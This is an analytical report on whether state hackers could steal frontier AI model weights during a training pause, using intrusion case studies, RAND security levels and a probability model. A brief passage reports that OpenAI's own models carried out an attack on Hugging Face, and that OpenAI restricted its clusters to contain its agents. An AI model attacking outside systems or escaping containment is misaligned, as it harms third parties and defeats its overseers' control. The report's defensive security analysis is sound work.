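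Walter may have been right about the footholds that investigators found, but the group was already making new ones by a quicker method. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how the group exploited zero-days in the programs that administrators use to manage many machines at once. Hackers who control such a program don't have to work through a network step by step, as they did at the water utility. The group also used the Silent Train relay network to copy data out of victims' networks, so the 2024 advisory's description of hackers who took little besides passwords and technical documents may no longer fit.

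### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon spied on Americans through their phone companies. The start of its campaign is much harder to date than the start of the SolarWinds attack. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* traces web addresses linked to the group back to May 2020, but these show only that it was preparing attacks of some kind by then. Researchers at Cisco, which makes much of the equipment in telecom networks, provided better evidence in 2025, when they reported that the hackers had kept their access in one case for more than three years.

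The first signs of Salt Typhoon came from federal government networks, not from the phone companies. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said in January 2025 that the agency's staff had spotted the hackers there first. The government began investigating the telecom breach in spring 2024, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks*.

By then the hackers had reached calling records and the portals that phone companies use for lawful surveillance, as CircleID's *Chinese Hackers Exploit U.S. Telecom Systems, Eviction Efforts Lag* reports. Officials believed the hackers wanted to work out who owned which phone and then spy on the calls and texts of people in government who interested them, according to the news item *Salt typhoon breach update* (2024).

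Salt Typhoon's hackers remained in telecom networks after investigators found them. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that in December 2024, more than half a year after the investigation began, the FBI and CISA had no timeline for removing them fully, and that up to 80 telecom and internet companies had probably been affected. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, later called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant" in the telecom networks, according to *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information*, which means they were still present.

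Politicians who have asked for proof that the hackers are gone haven't received it. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments and that he believed the hackers were "still inside", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents showing that they had fixed their networks, and neither supplied any, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. In February 2026 an FBI official said the threat from Salt Typhoon was "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026).

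One possible reason, unrelated to the hackers' skill, is that three Chinese state-owned carriers never removed their equipment and network links after losing their US licences. These may have helped keep the hackers' infrastructure running. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* cites a bipartisan House report of August 2026 for this.

An AI developer should be able to evict intruders more easily than a phone company can. A phone company has to keep its network running while it hunts for intruders, but a developer that finds one can disconnect the machines that hold the weights, especially if it has already stopped using the model.

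### Waiting to disrupt and waiting to steal

| Campaign | Time hidden | How found | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 23 months at the company; up to 297 days at customers | FireEye, a customer, investigated its own break-in | Spying on selected customers |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years at some victims; nine to ten months at Littleton | Microsoft and US agencies exposed the group; the FBI told Littleton | Mainly preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis |
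| Salt Typhoon | More than three years in one case | US officials spotted the group on federal networks | Spying on calls, texts and calling records |

The longest of these stays would outlast a pause of one or two years. Hackers other than saboteurs can also stay this long. Another China-linked group, Weaver Ant, was inside an Asian telecom company for more than four years before anyone detected it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026). All of these stays were several times as long as the 122-day median for espionage.

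SolarWinds and Littleton both learned of their intruders from somebody else. Large campaigns give outsiders many chances to notice. If hackers exploit 100 organisations and each has only a 1% chance of catching them, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and it can then warn the rest. If a group broke into a single AI developer with tools it had used nowhere else, only one victim could notice. The developer should be far more likely than 1% to catch the group, but it could not count on another victim to do so first, as FireEye did for SolarWinds.

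Volt Typhoon's five years are the most striking figure in the table and the hardest to apply to model weights. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told CBS News that the access had no economic or intelligence value. It was useful only in a crisis or a conflict. The group didn't know when a crisis would come, so it had good reason to wait, and waiting took little more than an occasional visit to renew the passwords. Sabotage would have exposed the hackers, but by then they would no longer have needed to hide.

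Hackers who want to steal a model's weights have much less reason to wait. Once they can reach the weights, they risk being found or losing access every day they wait. They might hold off for a better model, but none will come while training is halted. So if they have spent a year inside an AI developer's network without taking the weights, they probably haven't found a way to reach them.

Unlike Volt Typhoon, thieves who want the weights must also find a very large file, get permission to read it and send it out through connections the developer can monitor, while the developer can still stop them. Volt Typhoon's known thefts were of password databases, diagrams and operating documents, which are small by comparison. Salt Typhoon could collect calls and records bit by bit.

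But until the copying starts, a thief can be as quiet as Volt Typhoon, using valid accounts and the network's own tools, and returning now and then to check for a way to reach the weights. Discovery matters little to the thief once the whole file is out, so the riskiest part of the theft for the thief might last only hours or days after years of access. Volt Typhoon's record is good evidence that hackers can stay hidden for years, at least in weakly defended networks, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could finish copying the weights before being caught.

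## What did long-term intruders take from technology companies?

The closest public parallels to the theft of model weights are break-ins at technology companies, where state-sponsored hackers went after source code, chip designs and other technical secrets. For a developer planning a pause, it matters how soon after breaking in the hackers took these things. Suppose a group stays hidden for two years. If it copied everything of value in the first two weeks, a two-week pause would have been nearly as dangerous as a two-year one, and the two years show only how slow the defenders were to find it. If the group needed 20 months to reach the valuable files, a long pause would have given it enough time to steal them, while a short one would not.

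### The BRICKSTORM campaign

The hackers behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor, who stayed hidden for 393 days on average, mostly chose victims of this kind. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the American cases Mandiant had handled since March 2025. The victims included law firms, technology companies, providers of online software and firms that run business services for others. Google attributes the break-ins to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China.

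Yoder and colleagues suggest that the hackers may have wanted more than ordinary intelligence. Technical data from these companies could help them find new zero-days, and a software provider's network could give them a way into its customers' networks.

The hackers stayed hidden largely by putting BRICKSTORM on edge devices and other appliances that can't run the usual security tools. Some companies don't have a full list of these machines. From there the hackers usually moved to VMware's vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server). They logged in with valid passwords, which malware on the appliances had probably captured.

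Anyone who controls vCenter can copy a whole virtual machine, with all its files. In at least two cases the hackers copied the servers that held the company's passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the hackers copied a domain controller and deleted the copy within half an hour. They worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing and mostly night in the eastern United States.

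At one victim, the hackers appear to have used an automated tool to extract every login in a password vault. They also read email. At some victims they chose the mailboxes of developers and system administrators, and at others those of people whose work touched on China's economic or intelligence interests. In several cases they logged in to the company's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories of source code, as an engineer starting on a new project might.

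Yoder and colleagues don't say when any of this happened during the 393 days. In many cases the victim's logs no longer covered the break-in, and they may not have covered some of the thefts either.

### Passwords on the first day

The best-dated BRICKSTORM case comes from *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by CISA, the NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre. CISA helped an unnamed organisation investigate its break-in. On 11 April 2024, the hackers used a web server at the edge of the organisation's network to reach a domain controller and copied its password database. The next day they reached a second domain controller, deeper in the network, and copied its database too. From this second database they got the login of a contractor that managed some of the organisation's systems, and they used that login to get into vCenter and install BRICKSTORM.

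The hackers stole their first passwords at the very start of their known stay and kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity. The length of the stay therefore doesn't show how fast they worked.

But the hackers may have been inside before 11 April. By then, somebody had already planted a program on the web server that let the hackers control it from outside, and investigators couldn't tell when or how. The hackers could have spent months on that server before going further.

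Passwords are also only a way to get something else. The hackers took cryptographic keys from another server, which confirms users' identities when they log in to other services, but the report doesn't date that theft. It also doesn't describe what they did with their access over the following 17 months. CISA was still analysing the case when the report came out.

The agencies found BRICKSTORM mainly in government and information technology organisations. CrowdStrike, another security firm, has seen a group it calls Warp Panda target VMware systems at American legal, technology and manufacturing companies, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On VMware ‘Brickstorm’ Attacks*.

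### F5's source code

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct traffic to the right servers and control who may use an application. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 October, the company learned on 9 August that state-sponsored hackers had "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems. These included the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and the platform where its engineers share knowledge.

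The hackers copied portions of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. They also took details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their products. F5 found no sign that they had altered its code the way the SolarWinds hackers altered Orion's, and two outside security firms checked that conclusion.

F5 didn't say when the hackers first got in, as The Stack pointed out at the time. The fullest account comes from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed, as reported in Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025). They said the break-in began in late 2023, which would mean the hackers stayed for about 20 months. They blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless. The hackers reportedly got in through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed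 to the internet against the company's advice to customers. They then moved to F5's VMware systems, used BRICKSTORM, and did almost nothing for more than a year.

One of these people said the silence was a way to outlast the victim's logs, which many companies keep for only about a year because storing them is expensive.

Because of the long silence, the hackers probably took the source code either in the first few months or in roughly the last half-year. F5 hasn't said which. They may have taken some of the files late. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), a post by its head of security, says that the October 2025 updates fixed serious flaws described in the information the hackers had accessed. A company that sells security products would normally try to fix such flaws within months, so files about flaws that were still open in October 2025 were probably not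 two years old. This applies only to the files about flaws, and the hackers could still have copied the source code in their first month.

If the reported silence is real, these hackers were apparently willing to give up a year of spying to make themselves harder to trace. A group that behaved like this inside an AI developer could do nothing during the first year of a pause and still be a threat in the second.

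F5 may also have underestimated the flaws in its products. In October 2025 it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws, and it published a BIG-IP flaw it thought could only knock a system out of service. In March 2026 it found that attackers could use that flaw to run their own programs on the system, and were already doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified those attackers or shown that they learned of the flaw from F5's stolen files. Customers who installed the October update promptly may have avoided the attacks.

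### Two years inside NXP

NXP is a Dutch company that makes chips for smartphones, smartcards and electric cars. According to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, a Chinese-linked group known as Chimera was in NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. Van Gerven summarises the investigation in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems* puts the end in the spring of 2020. By either account, the group had access for a little over two years.

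The hackers found employees' details in old leaks from services such as LinkedIn and Facebook, then guessed passwords until some worked, so they don't seem to have needed any rare flaw to get in. NXP also used a second login check by phone, which the hackers got around by changing the phone numbers on the accounts, according to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years long hack*.

Once inside, the hackers searched NXP employees' mailboxes and shared drives "periodically", according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Spent 2+ Years Looting Secrets of Chipmaker NXP Before Being Detected*. This suggests that they collected material throughout their stay rather than in one big theft. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists the monitoring of employees' communications and the theft of chip designs. No public account dates the first theft of a design,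 so we can't tell how long the group took to reach one.

Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT discovered the break-in at NXP while working on a similar one at the airline Transavia, when they noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses, according to van Gerven. Otherwise, the group might have stayed for a third year. Mandiant found no malware sample or control address that BRICKSTORM's operators had used at more than one victim, which makes it less likely that investigating one of their break-ins will expose another.

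The public knows very little about what NXP lost. The company confirmed that the hackers took intellectual property, but said they caused no material damage. It mentioned the breach in its annual reports, but the details came out only when NRC published them in November 2023, more than three years after the breach was discovered. NXP said it hadn't told the public because it saw little risk of anyone using the data to copy its designs.

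That may be a fair judgement about chips, because a thief with a stolen design still needs a factory that can make the chip, and probably a lot of knowledge that isn't in the files. Stolen weights are much closer to a finished product, so an AI developer couldn't reassure itself as NXP did.

### What hackers do after discovery

The Microsoft case was much shorter than the others, and its most worrying part came after Microsoft had found the hackers. They belonged to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group in the Russian foreign intelligence service that the US government blamed for SolarWinds. According to a statement by Microsoft (2024), in late November 2023 they tried likely passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account. That account's permissions let them read a small share of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal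 staff. They copied some emails and attachments, and seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. At the time, it had no evidence that the hackers had reached any source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft reported that in the preceding weeks it had seen the hackers use information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems (quoted in Dissent, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*, 2024). It was still trying to evict them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024).

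Dwell time is counted only up to the day of discovery, so this case counts as a stay of less than two months. Yet the hackers seem to have reached the source code up to eight weeks after discovery. The emails had given them new ways in, and closing the original test account did not block those. An AI developer that catches an intruder in time would therefore also have to cancel every password and key that the intruder may have read.

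At one victim company, the hackers installed a new copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor on an internal vCenter server after the company had begun its investigation. They set it to wait until a date months ahead before contacting them. Until then it would send no signals for network monitoring to detect, so the company could have finished its clean-up, seen weeks of normal traffic and reasonably believed that the hackers were gone. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the hackers were watching the company's response and adapting to it.

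The hackers also typically used one copy of BRICKSTORM for most of their activity and kept two or more other infected appliances as spare ways back in. In several cases they had removed the backdoor from a machine before investigators arrived, and Mandiant found it only in old backups.

By 2026 some of these hackers had moved on to other tools. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo et al., 2026) describes a group called UNC6201, which overlaps with UNC5221, though Google doesn't treat the two as the same. UNC6201 had been exploiting a zero-day in a Dell product that protects virtual machines against data loss since at least mid-2024. Google revealed the flaw in February 2026, more than a year and a half later.

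In September 2025, the month Google published its main report on BRICKSTORM, the group replaced BRICKSTORM on some of these Dell appliances with GRIMBOLT, a new backdoor that is harder to analyze. Ukhanov and colleagues can't tell whether the hackers were reacting to the investigations or had already planned the change. Either way, a victim that searched only for BRICKSTORM files after the switch could have missed the hackers.

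### Did the theft come early or late?

| Victim | Time inside | Known losses | When the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed BRICKSTORM victim | At least 510 days | Account databases, cryptographic keys | First database on the first recorded day; no date for the keys |
| F5 | About 20 months, according to unnamed sources | Portions of source code, details of unfixed flaws | Not published; some of the details of flaws probably late |
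| NXP | A little over two years | Chip designs and other intellectual property | Apparently at intervals; no date for the first theft |
| Microsoft | Six or seven weeks before discovery | Emails and documents | Before discovery; the hackers reached some source code up to eight weeks after it |

These cases show fairly clearly that hackers take passwords as soon as they can, because they need them to move around. The cases are poor evidence of when hackers take anything else. No public account dates the first theft of technical secrets, the nearest equivalents of weights, at F5 or NXP. The 20 months at F5 and the two years at NXP are therefore closer to upper limits than to estimates of how long it takes to get from a foothold to a company's most valuable files. The hackers reached those files at some point before they were discovered, perhaps long before.

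Even hackers who work quickly have a reason to stay, because engineers keep writing code and designing chips, new flaws turn up, and mailboxes fill with new messages. A group that reached NXP's designs within three months would still have had plenty to collect in the remaining two years. A finished model's weights don't change, so a group that has copied them has little more to gain from that model, though it might stay for the research or the next model. The first theft therefore matters most for weights, but investigators of these cases have been unable to date the first theft, or have chosen not to.

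Even if more companies published the dates of thefts, those dates would probably make hackers look slower than they are. Suppose a company keeps its logs for a year and discovers an intruder after 20 months. Its logs may show a theft in the fifteenth month, but they no longer cover the third. The thefts that investigators can date will therefore tend to be late ones. The hint about F5's files may partly reflect this, since F5 could only look for stolen files in the evidence it still had. Its head of security noted that some of its findings rested on "available logs".

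The breaches at F5 and NXP better support the premise that hackers with a foothold will eventually reach the weights. At the Littleton utility the hackers never gained control of anything, but at both of these companies they reached secrets central to the business. Even F5, which sells security products, had controls that its own head of security admitted were "uneven". However, we can't tell from these cases how often intruders succeed, because a group that spent two years in a company's network without finding anything worth taking would be much less likely to make the news.

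Many employees also need daily access to source code and chip designs. BRICKSTORM's operators could download repositories because they had the login of someone with permission to do so, and a large software company has many such people. An AI developer can give far fewer people permission to copy its weights, and it may need even fewer during a pause.

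## What stands between a foothold and stolen model weights?

To steal a model's weights, a spy with a foothold at an AI developer must learn how the network is laid out, take control of an account with permission to access the weights, reach a machine that stores or runs them, and copy the weights out before anyone notices. Waiting helps a great deal with some of these steps and very little with others.

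### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, which it calls attack vectors. Many are ordinary, such as cracking passwords or exploiting a known flaw in software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product or, at the extreme, using military force. A developer that blocks most of them is still exposed to the rest. Excellent encryption, for example, doesn't help if a researcher has left an unprotected copy of the weights on another server. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

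RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by what they can put into a single operation. For each class, it describes a security level (SL), the protection a developer would need to stop most operations by attackers in that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also gives the full definitions of the classes.

| Attackers | People | Time | Budget | Level needed |
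|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state-sponsored groups in a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
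| The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

By definition, the top class of attackers has about 1,000 people "spending years" on one target. Those years cover the whole operation, which can last much longer than the attackers' time inside the victim's network. They might study the developer's suppliers and build tools for 18 months, then break in and finish within a week. They could also start this work before the pause begins.

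During a long pause, a developer at SL3 would be relying on its defences for longer than the level assumes. SL3 is meant to stop ten professionals who work for several months. In six months, they would put in five person-years of work. If they kept going through a two-year pause, they would put in 20, four times as much but still well below the 100 of a standard state operation.

The top levels are informed guesses. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

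### Learning the network

An intruder has to find out where the developer keeps the weights, which people and programs use them, and what the security team watches. Much of this can be done without attracting attention, because someone with a valid account can read internal documents and messages without breaking into anything else. In 2023 an intruder compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system, exposing details of how its AI systems were designed, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

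More time helps an intruder learn the network, but the benefit probably doesn't last long. Mandiant's red teams usually reach their objectives in an ordinary company within a week. An AI developer's network is presumably harder to understand, but after some months an intruder would mostly be keeping up with changes. RAND recommends that even a developer at SL3 assume an attacker may have spent longer researching the system than the people who built it. At SL4 the developer also keeps the design of its weight security secret, which slows an intruder's learning.

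### Getting the right account

Waiting helps most with accounts, because people make mistakes at unpredictable times. The hackers who broke into LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, the program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was still vulnerable. Intruders can't plan on that particular mistake, but those who can wait two years can exploit any similar one that somebody makes in that time.

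The number of people with access to the weights matters more the longer the intruder can wait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that gives an intruder control of their account. If 100 people have access, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is about 4% over two weeks but 87% over two years. If 20 people have access, the two-year figure falls to 33%. A developer that could accept 100 people having access during a short pause might therefore want far fewer during a long one.

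At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own programs on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Some experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

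SL3 also makes a single stolen login less useful. Permissions expire and users must renew them, so an intruder can't just store one for later. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any full copy of the weights, and two people must approve changes to the code that controls access. An intruder who has waited a year for one engineer's account may lose it before getting another. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the access code takes effect, because an intruder who controlled two employees' machines could otherwise propose and approve the change while both employees slept.

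A government with years to spend can also bribe an employee or get somebody hired. RAND lists both among its 38 attack vectors, and the experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets, as The Cipher Brief notes. A two-week pause is too short for a hired spy to earn trust and move into the right team. But a longer pause also gives more chances to catch the spy, because SL3 requires that anyone with access to the weights be extensively screened every six months. Somebody who got access at the start of a two-year pause would face about four screenings.

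### Reaching the weights

The weights are in storage and in the memory of every machine that runs the model. Encryption protects the stored file, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing can protect them during use as well. The chip decrypts them only inside a sealed area, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for everyday use on AI chips.

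An intruder who can't reach these machines today may be able to when someone discovers a new flaw. Much of the internet relies on OpenSSL, a program that encrypts connections. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in it over nine years, or about one every five months. At that rate, the chance of a new one during a two-week pause is about 9%, but we would expect four or five during a two-year pause. Most would be useless against a particular network, and a developer at SL3 installs critical updates on its main systems within seven days. But an intruder who already has a foothold and knows the network is well placed to exploit a flaw before the update is installed.

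The intruder can also wait for a configuration mistake. RAND's examples include researchers at Microsoft who accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. The risk depends partly on how many copies of the weights exist. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to other servers, and the developer may not know about every copy. SL3 restricts the weights to a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't copy them on their own. If the developer stops making copies and changes its systems less often during a pause, waiting for a mistake should be less likely to work.

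Meanwhile, the developer gets more chances to find the intruder. At SL3 it checks frequently for signs of a break-in, and compares the software that protects the weights with a trusted master copy to detect tampering. It may also set traps, such as a fake weights file that no employee has any reason to open, stored on a badly protected server, though many experts doubt that these work. At SL4 the developer continually checks every device with access, and stores its monitoring logs on hardware that prevents anyone from editing them, so hackers can't delete entries to cover their tracks, as Volt Typhoon did.

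These checks won't necessarily expose the foothold. If a spy controls a mail server but hasn't touched any machine near the weights, checks of those machines won't find them. Such a spy may be fairly safe waiting another month, and faces most of the danger when trying to get closer. To find the spy, the developer would also need to search the dull parts of its network, where hackers like those behind BRICKSTORM prefer to stay.

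### Copying two terabytes

Until the copying starts, an intruder with more time has more chances. The time it takes to copy the file is then an obstacle, because the connection limits how fast the data can leave.

The weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB), an intruder who can copy out 100 GB a day needs 20 days to steal them. At 10 GB a day the theft takes 200 days, and at 1 GB a day about five and a half years. A thief who takes 200 days normally risks ending up with a model that the developer has already surpassed, but a halt in training makes that less likely.

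The thief may not need the whole file, however. A model still works fairly well if the numbers that make up its weights are stored less precisely. Cutting them from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks the file to a quarter. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would leave a sixteenth of the original file to steal. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size, or 200 GB for this model.

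The next table includes RAND's example limits on output. The SL3 limit applies to researchers who run their own programs on the weights, the SL4 limit to every continuous connection out of the protected area, and the SL5 limit to everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper.

| Output | Time to copy all 2,000 GB | Time to copy 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 2 days |
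| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1 GB a day | About 5½ years | 200 days |
| SL3 example: 1% of the file a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 example: 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 example: 50 GB a month | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |

These times assume the thief uses the entire allowance, leaving nothing for legitimate work, so a real theft would take longer or attract attention.

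The SL4 row shows how easily a developer could set the yearly limit on outgoing data too high. If it allows 5% of the full file to leave each year, a thief could take everything useful in two years, which is as long as the pauses some people want. If it instead allows 5% of the effective size, as RAND's advice implies, the limit is 10 GB a year and the theft takes 20 years.

SL5 relies mainly on protections other than the limit shown in the table, which is why it looks weaker than SL4 there. The weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies running in tamper-proof devices that can't output them. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the network. Each disk may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, so a thief would have to get ten full disks past the reviewers to steal even the 200 GB version.

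At SL3, RAND suggests that up to about 50 approved researchers could each have an output quota of 1 GB a month. An intruder would need nearly 17 years to take 200 GB through one of these accounts, but four months through all 50. Together, the 50 quotas allow 600 GB a year, or 30% of this model's full size. RAND's example of an overall limit is 1%, so a developer would have to enforce an overall limit as well as the individual quotas.

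A limit that is safe for a short pause may be too high for a long one. At 1 GB a day, a thief could take 14 GB in two weeks, or 7% of the 200 GB effective size. In two years the total would be 730 GB, more than three times that size. To keep it below 200 GB for two years, the developer would have to set the limit below about 270 MB a day. If the intruder might already have been copying for a year when the pause began, the limit drops to about 180 MB a day. A sensible developer would set it well below either figure, because nobody knows how small a useful copy could be.

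Limits this strict don't suit a popular product. If a typical answer is 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes, 270 megabytes would cover only about 90,000 answers a day. A developer could run the model in several protected data centres, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into more than one could copy a different part of the file from each. These problems may be why the experts disagreed so much about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful defence that need not disrupt normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different models, since a model used by only a few researchers needs to send out far less data than one that serves the public.

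Intruders may also try to get around the limit. If software enforces it, an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to raise it. If it covers only some connections, intruders will look for one it doesn't cover. SL4 therefore calls for hardware limits on every connection, such as cables that can carry only so much data.

Even a perfect limit would not protect the developer's research, because the idea behind a better training method may fit in a short document or a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing such ideas. An intruder who failed to get the weights in two years could still leave with much of what the developer knew about making them. Unlike the weights, a stolen method is useful only to someone who has the data, computers and engineers to train a model.

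### How secure are the developers?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary work could take years, so a developer that wanted SL5 for a long pause might have to start well before the pause began.

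Anthropic's statements in 2026 don't suggest that it can stop the best state-sponsored groups. If it were confident that it could, it would have had little reason to delay pretraining for the sake of security. OpenAI restricted its research clusters mainly to contain its own agents. The restrictions should also make it harder for a spy to copy data out, but they don't mean that OpenAI claims it can stop a state.

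Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a developer has reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who have a similar five-level scale for research secrets, write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which are meant to stop amateurs and opportunists.

### Known break-ins

The most relevant recent break-ins were at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It discovered the first on 6 October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in some cases the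 hackers also reached datasets and partly built AI models.

Then, on 23 October, hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. By the next day, they had used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, Greig reports. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, and it blamed criminals rather than spies. But the second break-in, which was quick enough to fit within a two-week pause, shows that hackers who come in through the right supplier may need very little time to get close to valuable files.

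The July attack on Hugging Face isn't evidence of what spies have done, because OpenAI's own models carried it out.

Chinese companies have also found a way to copy much of what a model can do without breaking in. The method, called distillation, is to collect a huge number of the model's answers and train another model on them. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

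Distillation requires no foothold, but it does require access to a model that is in use, so a halt in training wouldn't prevent it unless public use also stopped. A government that can distill a released model may be less eager to steal its weights, since it can get part of the benefit with less effort. It can't distill a model that the developer keeps to itself. The Cipher Brief argues that such unreleased models are the greater concern for American security, partly because rivals could use them to speed up their own AI research. If a pause kept a developer's best model unreleased, theft would be almost the only way for rivals to get it.

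### What we can learn from silence

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. But RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. It doesn't attribute either leak to a state.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A government could run a stolen model in secret. The victim may prefer to keep quiet, as NXP largely did for more than three years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

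Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model's weights, and that one in five such thefts would become public. Having heard of none, we should lower our estimate only to about 44%. If just one in 20 would become public, we should lower it to about 49%.

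## How does the risk from one hidden foothold grow with the length of a pause?

Suppose a state-sponsored group already has one foothold at an AI developer on the day a pause begins. To steal the weights, the group has to reach them before the developer's staff find the intrusion. We can put rough numbers on this. They are only illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of how long spies take to get from a foothold to a frontier model's weights, but they show how the length of the pause affects the risk and which guesses matter most.

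### Two clocks

The risk depends partly on how long the developer takes to find the intruder. We assume that the chance of discovery is the same on every day of the pause and that discovery ends the intrusion. If intruders stay hidden for 393 days on average, as they did in the BRICKSTORM cases, the daily chance of discovery is one in 393, or about 0.25%.

The other clock measures the time until the intruder has the weights. We assume the intruder must complete three stages: taking over an account with permission to access the weights, reaching a machine that holds them, and copying them out. The three stages together take 365 days on average, or about four months each, so the intruder has a 3 in 365 chance (about 0.82%) of finishing the current stage on any given day.

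Let s be the daily chance of finishing a stage, d the daily chance of discovery and T the length of the pause in days, and let x = (s + d)T. Then:

Chance of theft by day T = (s/(s + d))³ × [1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2)]

Each event the two clocks produce is either a finished stage or a discovery, and the chance that it is a finished stage is s/(s + d). The intruder wins only if the first three events are all finished stages, so the formula cubes that chance.

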